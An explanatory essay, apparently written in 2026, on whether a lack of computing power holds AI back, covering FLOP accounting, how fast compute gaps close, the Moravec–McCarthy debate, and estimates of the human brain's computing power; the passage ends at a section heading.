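# Does a lack of human-level computing power hold back AI, and how fast does hardware progress remove the limit?

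## What it means for computing power to limit AI

Every artificial intelligence (AI) system is a program running on a computer, so the amount of arithmetic the computer can do limits what the program can do. Researchers have disagreed since the 1970s about how much this limit matters. Some, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, expected machines to match people roughly when hardware became as powerful as the human brain. Others thought that nobody knew how to write the necessary program, however fast the computer was. The disagreement matters for forecasting because hardware, unlike ideas, improves at a fairly regular pace. If the main obstacle is a lack of computing power, forecasters can estimate when there will be enough.

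### Counting computation

*Compute* is the amount of calculation that someone uses or has available. Its unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Our World in Data, a publisher of research data, counts one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division as one FLOP. ("Floating-point" refers to the way computers store numbers with decimal places.) The unit of speed is FLOP/s, the number of these operations a machine does per second. People use "compute" loosely for both the amount and the speed. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on hardware and AI, compares the amount to the length of a road, which is fixed, while the time needed to travel it depends on the vehicle.

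AI systems use computing power in two phases, training and inference. During training, developers feed a model examples and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to improve its predictions. During inference, the finished model runs on new input with its parameters unchanged. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes its answer one token at a time.

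The computation needed to run or train a model on each token depends largely on the model's size. Running it takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training does the same work and then calculates how to correct every parameter, which takes about 4 more FLOP, for a total of 6. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this standard approximation to a list of openly available models. One of them, Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

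That is a small model. Grok 4 had the largest training run listed in July 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all eight billion people alive each did one calculation per second without a break, they would need about two billion years to do as many.

Nvidia's H100 chip, which analysts often use as a yardstick, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the number format common in training. Real programs run well below the peak because the chip's arithmetic units sit idle when numbers arrive late from memory or from other chips. Large training runs reach 40% to 70% of peak speed, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). At 40%, training Qwen3-8B would take about 135 years on a single H100, or seven weeks on a thousand of them.

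The last basic quantity is price-performance, or how much compute a dollar buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) expresses it as FLOP/s per dollar of a chip's price, adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. If the chip lasts three years and runs at 40% of its peak, each dollar of its price buys about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. On those assumptions, training Qwen3-8B used up about $1.1 million worth of chips, and training Grok 4 about $330 million. These figures exclude electricity, buildings, staff and all the trial runs before the final one.

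### Three different shortages

"There isn't enough compute" can mean three different things, and arguments about AI go wrong when people slide from one to another.

A limit on computing power can mean that nobody can afford to train a capable system, in which case the system doesn't exist, even if there is enough hardware to run it. Training compute is a total, so a developer with fewer chips can reach it by training for longer, but only up to a point. A run that would take twenty years is not worth starting, because somebody who waits and buys better chips will finish sooner.

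A lack of computing power can also mean that no available machine can run even one copy of the system at a useful speed. The requirement is a rate of computation, and Moravec had this shortage in mind when he compared computers with brains. The shortage is a matter of degree, since a computer that is a thousand times too slow can still run the program if it has enough memory, but would take almost three years to do a day's work.

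Computing power can also limit AI when one copy of a program runs well, but copies cost too much or there are too few chips for everyone who wants one. *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), from the forecasting project AI Impacts, defines human-level hardware as a machine that does as many computations per second as a brain at no greater cost than a human. Assuming that human labour costs very roughly $100 an hour and that hardware lasts about three years, it sets a maximum purchase price of $2.6 million. A $50 million computer could run one human-level program and still be about twenty times too expensive to compete with a person.

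For models built in the current way, training takes far more computing power than running one copy. Qwen3-8B needs 16 billion FLOP per token, or 1.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s at ten tokens a second. That is about one six-thousandth of an H100's peak speed, so anybody with the hardware to train the model can run it. By the two rules of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and running takes 2, so the compute that trained a model could instead run it over three times as many tokens as its training data held. For Qwen3-8B that is about 108 trillion tokens. The chips that trained a system can therefore run a great many copies of it as soon as it is finished, which is where the idea of a hardware overhang comes from.

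The number of copies is much harder to estimate, because it depends on what counts as one worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated it for GPT-5. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, and that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Together with data on how many messages users exchange, this suggested about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so if GPT-5 needed as many tokens as a person for the same job, it could do the work of 80 million people. But it may need more. Based on the tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that people had also been timed on, the estimate falls to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

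The older method, which divides the hardware's computing speed by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000 workers if the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Two reasonable definitions therefore give worker counts that differ by a factor of seventy for the same chips. Neither figure means that GPT-5 could replace that many people, since it could do only part of most jobs.

Companies were short of compute for running models in 2026. In June, Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because demand exceeded capacity, and Meta told its staff to conserve tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, citing the *Financial Times*). In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription when demand for its model Astra strained its systems. It had expanded its compute 9.5-fold since 2023, according to *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov,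 2026). These episodes are good evidence that chips for running models are scarce. Because the models in question already existed and worked, the episodes are poor evidence that a lack of compute stops anyone from training a better one, except insofar as running and training models compete for the same chips.

### The accounting

Whichever shortage is at issue, the sums have the same form. On one side is the compute somebody has:

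available compute = budget × price-performance

The compute the task requires falls as algorithms improve. A method that reaches the same result with half the calculation halves the requirement. Compute limits AI as long as the task requires more than is available, and the gap is the ratio between required and available compute.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two steps between spending money and getting AI performance. Hardware price-performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations produce. Both improve with time, so the price of a fixed result drops. For example, training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall in four years, or nearly fourfold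 a year. Image classification was an unusually popular research problem, though, so other tasks may not get cheaper as fast.

Many forecasters hold the computing requirement fixed at what some base year's methods would need, and count better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. They call the total *effective compute*, a term that Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI used in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, writes it as the product of software quality, FLOP per dollar, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. Counting algorithms this way doesn't change the arithmetic, but it makes it easy to see that the yearly growth factors multiply. If each year budgets double, chips give 1.33 times as much computing per dollar, and algorithms improve 1.5-fold, effective compute grows about fourfold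 a year.

The cost of running a model also depends on both hardware and algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) examined what users pay to run models at a fixed level of performance. For openly downloadable models, the price fell by a factor of about three each year even after adjusting for cheaper hardware, and the paper attributes the remaining decline to better algorithms.

Developers have different amounts of compute, so a limit can disappear for one and persist for another. Suppose a large company has just become able to train some system, and a university lab has one ten-thousandth of the company's budget. If the lab's budget stays flat, only better chips and better algorithms can close the 10,000-fold gap.

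### How long a gap lasts

If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the gap shrinks by that factor every year. It closes when the growth factor, multiplied by itself once for each year, equals the original gap. Solving for the number of years T gives

T = ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a 100-fold gap. At fourfold yearly growth it lasts ln(100)/ln(4), about 3.3 years. At 1.3-fold growth, which is roughly what improving chips alone provide in the example above, it lasts about 17.6 years.

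| Size of the gap | Growth of 1.3× a year | Growth of 2× a year | Growth of 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 8.8 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 100-fold | 17.6 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000-fold | 26.3 years | 10.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 10,000-fold | 35.1 years | 13.3 years | 6.6 years |

If growth is fourfold a year, a forecaster who misjudges the gap by a factor of ten is wrong by only 1.7 years. Mistaking 1.3-fold growth for fourfold growth matters more, because a 100-fold gap takes almost eighteen years to close at the slower rate and about three at the faster one. The growth rate usually matters more than the size of the gap, so it is useful to check which rate a forecast uses. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold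 a year since 2023. A 100-fold gap would close in under three years at the first rate and in more than eleven at the second.

The size of the gap matters again when estimates of it differ by a factor of thousands, as they do for the brain. In 2017, AI Impacts applied this formula to the price of human-level hardware. Its estimates went from hardware already about seven times better than necessary to hardware over 400 times too expensive. With price-performance growing 16% a year, the estimated date for closing the gap ranged from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. At the longer-run growth rate of 78% a year, even the 400-fold gap would close in about ten and a half years.

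A constant growth rate is also a simplification. A company can decide to spend ten times as much on its next model, but such jumps cannot continue once a single training run takes up a large share of the world's AI chips. In a simple version of Davidson's model, effective compute in the largest training run grows about fivefold a year at first (0.7 powers of ten) and later about 2.5-fold (0.4 powers of ten). His best guess is that AI that can perform all of the economy's cognitive tasks requires four powers of ten more effective compute than AI that can perform a fifth of them. At an average growth of 0.5 powers of ten a year, that increase takes eight years. Replacing the people who do those tasks also takes enough hardware to run many copies of the AI, which Davidson treats as a separate condition.

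All of this assumes that some finite amount of compute would be enough. If the missing piece is an idea, more compute does not help. Davidson's summary of his framework, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, therefore allows some probability that with today's ideas "no amount would be enough". In that case, hardware would pass the human level without producing human-level AI. AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that hardware had already passed that level, and took its figures as some evidence against hardware being so important.

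## Moravec and McCarthy: was early AI waiting for faster computers?

In 1976 Hans Moravec was a student working on computer vision at Stanford University. His laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, needed at least ten seconds to apply one simple operation, such as subtracting the local average brightness, to a picture of 256 by 256 points. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argued that such machines had about a millionth of the processing power of the human nervous system, and that this shortage was one reason for AI's disappointing progress.

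Moravec based the figure partly on eyesight. About a million nerve fibres run from the eye to the brain, and the eye takes in about ten images a second. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of nerve cells that performs one simple operation, so he assumed that it performs a thousand operations on every point of every image. That makes 10 billion operations a second, 1.6 million times as many as the PDP-10 could do. He took off a factor of ten because a program would not need to apply every operation everywhere. A separate calculation treated each of 40 billion neurons as a switch that can flip once a millisecond, which made the whole nervous system about a million times as powerful as the computer.

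Moravec thought that more power would help researchers find the right programs as well as run them. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. Aircraft builders learned about lift and turbulence most effectively from aeroplanes that already flew, if badly. Fast computers would likewise let AI researchers try inefficient methods and improve the ones that worked, whereas slow ones forced them to look for efficient shortcuts that might not exist. He blamed the field's silence about the shortage of computing power on wishful thinking, fear of losing funding, and snobbery, since many leading researchers wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where the hard part is finding the laws.

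John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser, doubted these conclusions. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (29 May 1976), he wrote that the computers of the day could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. But with the ideas of the day, even a billion times more processing power might not be enough. He granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. These claims are compatible, because a faster computer makes the right program easier to discover even if a slow one could, in principle, run it.

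McCarthy also proposed a test. If brute force could solve vision, somebody should have been able to demonstrate it, slowly, on one picture. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could apply all thousand operations to a million-point picture in about 44 hours, and a newer model would need nine. Moravec had already used several times 44 hours of computer time. He had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, which McCarthy called "simply false".

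I think McCarthy was right about that, but his test does not address whether slow machines kept researchers from *finding* the methods. One 44-hour run is feasible, but a programmer who needs a thousand runs to get the program right would wait five years.

McCarthy still held his view in 2007, when he revised *What is artificial intelligence?*, his introduction for laymen. He wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Today's methods do not support this claim. Qwen3-8B, the small language model used as an example earlier, takes 16 billion operations per token (word fragment). At a million operations a second, roughly the PDP-10's speed, each token would take over four hours, and the model would need several thousand times the PDP-10's memory. A program that needs far less computation and memory may exist, but nobody has found one in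 fifty years.

Moravec's first forecast was also badly wrong. Computing had been getting ten times cheaper every five years, and he expected microprocessors to make it a thousand times cheaper over the next ten. By 1986, a million dollars would then buy human-equivalent power, which he put at a million PDP-10s. According to his later figures, a mid-1980s workstation cost about $10,000 and ran at about 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second), roughly the speed of a PDP-10. A million dollars therefore bought the equivalent of about a hundred PDP-10s, ten thousand times less than he had forecast. Part of the error was in his starting price. In 1976 he thought $1,000 could buy a machine only somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, but by his later account 1 MIPS did not become that cheap until 1990.

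### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, made a more careful estimate from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose it because robot vision programs did something similar, so he could compare the two directly. Each of the million fibres leaving the retina signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video. The retina is therefore worth

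100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

This is the speed of a computer running very efficient programs that each do the work of about a thousand neurons. It comes to 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

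The method is attractive partly because it requires no theory of how neurons compute. In the journal's *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), by Robin Hanson and others, one reader suggested that structures inside neurons do much of the brain's computing. Moravec replied that a 1,000-MIPS computer could match the retina's known output, however the retina produced it.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is harder to defend. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, or at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. With a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres, the ratio is at least 30,000, and it reaches 100,000 only if the retina is about a third of that maximum. He also had to assume that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per unit of volume as the retina. He admitted that this assumption could be wrong in either direction. The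 retina may have evolved to be unusually dense because vision is so important, or it may be less efficient than other tissue because it has to stay thin and transparent.

Anders Sandberg, another commentator, preferred to count neurons. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which would put the brain at 10¹² to 10¹³ instructions per second. Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but a smaller ratio means that it was too large. Sandberg's own rough estimate, from the number of signals passing between groups of neurons in the cortex, was 10¹⁶. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide because evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, and that counting signals measures the brain's activity, not its useful results. These arguments are reasonable, but sensible methods still give estimates that differ by up to a factor of 10,000.

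Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining 200 million positions a second. Ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer. That is one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to the strange problems of chess with that efficiency.

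However, nobody had measured that efficiency, and Moravec got it by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the brain estimate he was checking. If the brain can do the equivalent of 10¹⁶ instructions per second, Kasparov's efficiency was about 1/3,000, which is no harder to believe than Moravec's figure. Moravec put a person's capacity for general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, so he already accepted that brains can be extremely inefficient at unnatural tasks. The match counts a little against low estimates. If the brain could do only 10¹² instructions per second, Deep Blue would have had three times the power of Kasparov's entire brain and only just won. But this assumes that Deep Blue's search used computing power about as efficiently as human thought does, and its designers never tried to imitate human thought.

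### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

According to Moravec, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the computer available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. If a human brain is equivalent to 100 million MIPS, AI researchers were trying to imitate it with the computing power of an insect. Early AI centres had some of the largest machines of their day. Then funding fell and the number of research groups grew, so laboratories used each improvement in technology to buy cheaper computers instead of faster ones.

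| Period | Typical computer in AI research | Speed | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A good fraction of 1 MIPS | A few million dollars |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | Just under 1 MIPS | $1 million |
| Early 1980s | Vax | 1 MIPS | $100,000 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | About 1 MIPS | $10,000 |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | 1 MIPS | $1,000 |

Once prices could hardly go lower, computer speeds began to rise, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs improved over the same years. At 10 MIPS, computers could read most printed text, using hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992, Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University, could recognise several thousand words spoken by any English speaker. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of extra signal-processing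 circuitry, and it had learned from hundreds of hours of recorded speech. Vehicles with 100 MIPS on board followed roads over long distances.

This is what one would expect if computing power had been the obstacle, but other explanations fit too. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that the successes Moravec cited came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided those subjects because the work required fast machines, and had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Progress in the subjects they avoided is little evidence of what held up the problems they chose. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. That explains why he expected reasoning programs to need computing power too, but he was also conceding that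 they needed knowledge.

Hanson also asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or the best one anybody had. If it depended on the typical one, the field could have sped up by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depended on the best one, Moravec needed to show that this had not become faster either, and a few AI laboratories had owned Connection Machines with thousands of processors. Moravec had tried one in 1992, but its processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 MIPS from his desktop computer.

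Moravec worked out an example of firing researchers to buy more computing power. Suppose human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a standard research computer has 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with standard computers would get enough power in year 20. Ten researchers with the whole budget would get it in year 14. But Moravec did not believe ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. So even in his model, computing power sets the earliest possible date, and too little experimentation can delay it.

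Chess comes closest to a controlled comparison. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, while the rest of AI had 1 MIPS. Over forty years, chess programs went from atrocious play to beating the world champion, with a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they examined. But chess suits brute force better than most problems do. Wlodzislaw Duch, who also commented on the essay, pointed to Japan's fifth-generation computer project as an example on the other side. The project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, but it achieved little.

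I think 1 MIPS was too little for seeing, hearing and reading, since the programs that eventually did these things well used ten to a hundred times as much. Those programs also learned from examples, though. Fast computers made this practical, but people still had to work out how to do it, so more power alone might not have been enough. The record also ends at a few hundred MIPS, so it cannot show that 100 million MIPS would be enough for everything a person does.

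### A brain for $1,000

Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the human brain's computing power, and that those of 2008 would surpass it. He did not expect human-level AI in 2008, though, because nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. He thought such machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000". Given how fast prices were falling, he expected this in the 2020s.

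David Villa, another reader, objected that $20 million was a small price for proving that human-level AI is possible, especially if slightly more money could produce something better than human. Moravec answered that a real project would cost at least hundreds of millions, and nobody with that much money thought it would pay off. He was right about the funders of 1998, but wrong to treat their indifference as permanent. The $1,000 threshold is also very strict. AI Impacts' calculation, described earlier, allows 2,600 times as much, or $2.6 million, for a machine that replaces one worker. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, hardware would meet that looser threshold about eleven years sooner.

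Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, expected somebody to build a human-level system by the time the hardware cost about $1 million. By Grace's reading of Moravec's price curve, $1,000 bought 2.3 million MIPS in 2015, so a computer with 100 million MIPS (10¹⁴ instructions per second) cost about $43,000, less than many people earn in a year. But nobody in 2015 had a program that could make such a computer a general-purpose worker. Either matching the brain takes much more than 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or by then the main obstacle was something other than the computing power to run one copy of a human-level system.

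Moravec's estimate of the brain had not stood still either. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gives its history:

| Date of estimate | Method | Operations per second | What he expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Counting switching operations in the brain | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars and taking about ten years |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
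| 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

Between the last two rows, the estimate rose tenfold and the target price fell tenfold, so each dollar had to buy a hundred times as much computing. The predicted date hardly changed, because new data happened to show that prices were falling faster than he had thought.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998, first written in 1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put Moravec's figure at the bottom of a range of estimates for the brain's computing power. He calculated the top by counting signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, every connection carries about 100 signals a second, and each signal contains perhaps 5 bits. That gives about 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true number could not be much higher but might be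 much lower, since the brain seems to use many neurons to send the same message.

The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Bostrom's lower bound for human-level computing power, 10¹⁴, was about six doublings away. He expected supercomputers to reach it between 2004 and 2008, depending on whether a doubling took 12 or 18 months, and to reach the upper bound, 10¹⁷, between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for access to such machines. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ by October 2005, within the period he forecast for the lower bound. A hundred H100 chips now have a combined peak of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At $26,000 each, they cost $2.6 million, which is AI Impacts' price limit.

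Bostrom argued that AI's failures during the 1-MIPS decades were no evidence against its future, because the hardware was far too weak for even good ideas to succeed. I find this convincing, and it requires only that 1 MIPS was too little. Predicting success required many more assumptions, and Bostrom's held up less well. He guessed that neuroscience would explain the brain's basic learning principles by about 2012. He also wrote that backpropagation, a way of training neural networks by working backwards from their errors, "doesn't scale well", but developers now use it to train the largest models. By 2008 Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50%.

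### The forecast in 2026

Moravec said that home computers would offer 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, before 2030. At the H100's price of about $26,000, $1,000 buys about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is only a fraction of one chip, but gaming cards give a similar figure. Nvidia's RTX 4080, released in 2022 at $1,199, peaks at just under 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in standard 32-bit arithmetic and is faster in the less precise formats that AI programs often use. Both figures are a little under half of 10¹⁴. Prices have also risen since Moravec wrote. The essayist Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, converts $1,000 in 1998 to about $2,229 now, which buys 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at the H100's rate.

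An instruction is not a FLOP, though. Moravec took his MIPS figures from tests of how fast computers run ordinary programs, whereas a graphics chip reaches its peak speed only when it can do thousands of similar calculations at once. In Grace's conversion, 2.3 million MIPS corresponds to about 10¹² FLOP/s. If the same ratio applies to faster machines, 10¹⁴ instructions per second is about 4.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and Moravec was almost exactly right, although the conversion is too rough for the close match to mean much. *122 Years of Moore's Law* (2021), an investor's account of the long fall in computing prices, switches from Intel's general-purpose processors to Nvidia's graphics chips in its later years because those chips suit neural networks better. Moravec's forecast works because AI turned out to need arithmetic that these chips do cheaply. $1,000 buys far less computing power for programs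 that cannot split their work into many similar calculations.

The forecast for memory was much less accurate. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which comes to 100 million megabytes. He noted that computers had always had about one megabyte per MIPS, so memory should have kept up with speed. The RTX 4080 has 16,000 megabytes, about one six-thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

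Still, this was an impressive forecast of hardware prices about three decades ahead. Gwern calls the version in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* "remarkably accurate", and if anything it was too cautious, because it predicted only 10¹³ operations per second. But a correct price forecast doesn't show that the estimate of the brain's computing power was right. Nobody can yet buy a $1,000 computer that does everything a person can. If one appears in 2035, it will still be unclear whether 10¹⁴ was the right number, because the programs may have taken longer than the hardware.

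Moravec also predicted in 1998 that training would take much more powerful computers than use. Robots would need modest processors, while computers at the factory with perhaps 1,000 times the power would work through large sets of training examples and copy the results into every robot. He was right that training would need more power, and his ratio was roughly right for small models. Training Qwen3-8B in three months would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is about 2,000 times Moravec's figure for a brain. Training Grok 4 in the same time would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 600,000 times his figure.

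Moravec was wrong about what the programs would look like. In his 1998 replies, he expected learning systems specialised for particular situations to be much better for robots than neural networks. 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave that year, reports him saying that AI was broadly on the path he had predicted. But he had imagined modular programs with hand-coded abilities, and had not expected networks that learn their abilities from data to get so far so quickly. Handley (2026), in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial*, reports that Moravec thought progress was even faster than expected.

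Some researchers now hold a stronger form of Moravec's thesis than he did. Samuel Albanie, a former computer vision researcher who now evaluates AI systems, calls it the "Compute Theory of Everything". In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) describes spending months at Oxford designing specialised networks, which a simple system with far more training compute outperformed in early 2021. He connects this with Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that methods that use more computation keep outperforming methods that build in human knowledge. Because much larger computing clusters are on the way, Albanie expects AI to keep improving.

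Albanie's experience is the kind of evidence that was missing in 1976, when McCarthy could fairly reply that nobody had a program that more computing power would make intelligent. But that evidence concerns training compute, and even a correct retina calculation would not show how much training a human-level system needs.

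## How much computing power the human brain is worth

Moravec's retina calculation put the brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and Bostrom's count of signals between neurons gave 10¹⁷. Other published figures run from 10¹² to 10⁴³. Better data about neurons would narrow this range, but much of the spread comes from people estimating different things. Tracking every molecule in a brain takes far more computing power than doing a person's job.

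In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for every cognitive task a human brain can do, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour or reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week. He asks how many would be enough because he sees no exact equivalent, just as no exact number of bricks is equivalent to a steel bridge. An engineer can still estimate how many bricks would do the work of the steel, but if the answer is 100,000, a better design might need far fewer.

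### Copying a brain or matching it

Simulating the brain's biology means calculating what its parts do, at a chosen level of detail. Reproducing the brain's function means turning the same inputs into the same outputs, by any method. Matching its performance is easier still, because a program only has to do a task as well as a person does and doesn't have to give the same answers as any particular person.

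*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. A working copy of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

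In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing power running a human brain would take at various levels of detail. The table lists their figures, as reported by Carlsmith and Grace, alongside current hardware prices. At the H100 price and three-year lifespan used earlier, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs about $1 an hour if the chip always runs at its peak speed. A spike is the electrical pulse that a neuron sends to other neurons.

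| What the computer simulates | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | $1 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | $1,000 |
| Detailed electrical behaviour of each neuron | 10²² | $10 million |
| The chemistry inside the cells | 10²⁵ | $10 billion |
| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | $1 trillion |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | More money than exists |

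In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants thought an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spikes and cell chemistry, which corresponds to 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues write that it is still unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. For example, nobody knows how much the brain's non-neuronal cells matter.

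They also report that researchers have used large clusters of graphics chips to run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, with simplified neurons. The main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains are now memory and the speed of connections between chips, rather than raw processing power. So FLOP/s are only part of what is needed even to copy a brain. For AI, the rows of the table that require the most computing power matter only if the details they simulate turn out to be necessary for thinking well.

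### Counting the signals

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method. It starts from the idea that a process inside a brain cell affects behaviour only if it changes the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out everything else.

Most of these signals are spikes that cross the synapses between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Carlsmith's estimate is

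10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second

Neurons fire much less often on average than many older estimates assumed. Bostrom, for instance, assumed 100 signals a second. Individual neurons can fire that fast, but the brain does not have enough energy for that to be the average. In a 2003 study that Carlsmith cites, Peter Lennie calculated from the energy each spike uses that neurons in the cortex fire about 0.16 times a second on average. At 1.8 spikes a second, they would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and at 13, more than the whole body uses. If Bostrom had assumed 0.1 to 1 spike a second, his estimate would have been about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

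Next, we need to estimate how much arithmetic each spike is worth. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. This counts as one addition, or one FLOP. Measurements suggest that a synapse's strength carries only a few bits of information, so Carlsmith guesses that low-precision, 8-bit numbers would be enough.

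Real synapses are more complicated. They release their chemicals partly at random, and their effect on the next neuron rises and fades over several milliseconds. One published estimate allows 40 FLOP for that rise and fall. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP per spike as his upper figure, to cover this and leave some room for other complications:

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

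This calculation counts no computation for a synapse while no spike is crossing it. Some simulations instead update every synapse a thousand times a second, even when it is idle. That takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, which must then be multiplied by the FLOP per update. Carlsmith regards this constant updating as an engineering inefficiency. He is probably right in principle, but today's AI chips are much better at doing the same arithmetic on everything than at skipping the idle parts, so real hardware could lose much of the reduction in computation.

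### Deciding when to fire

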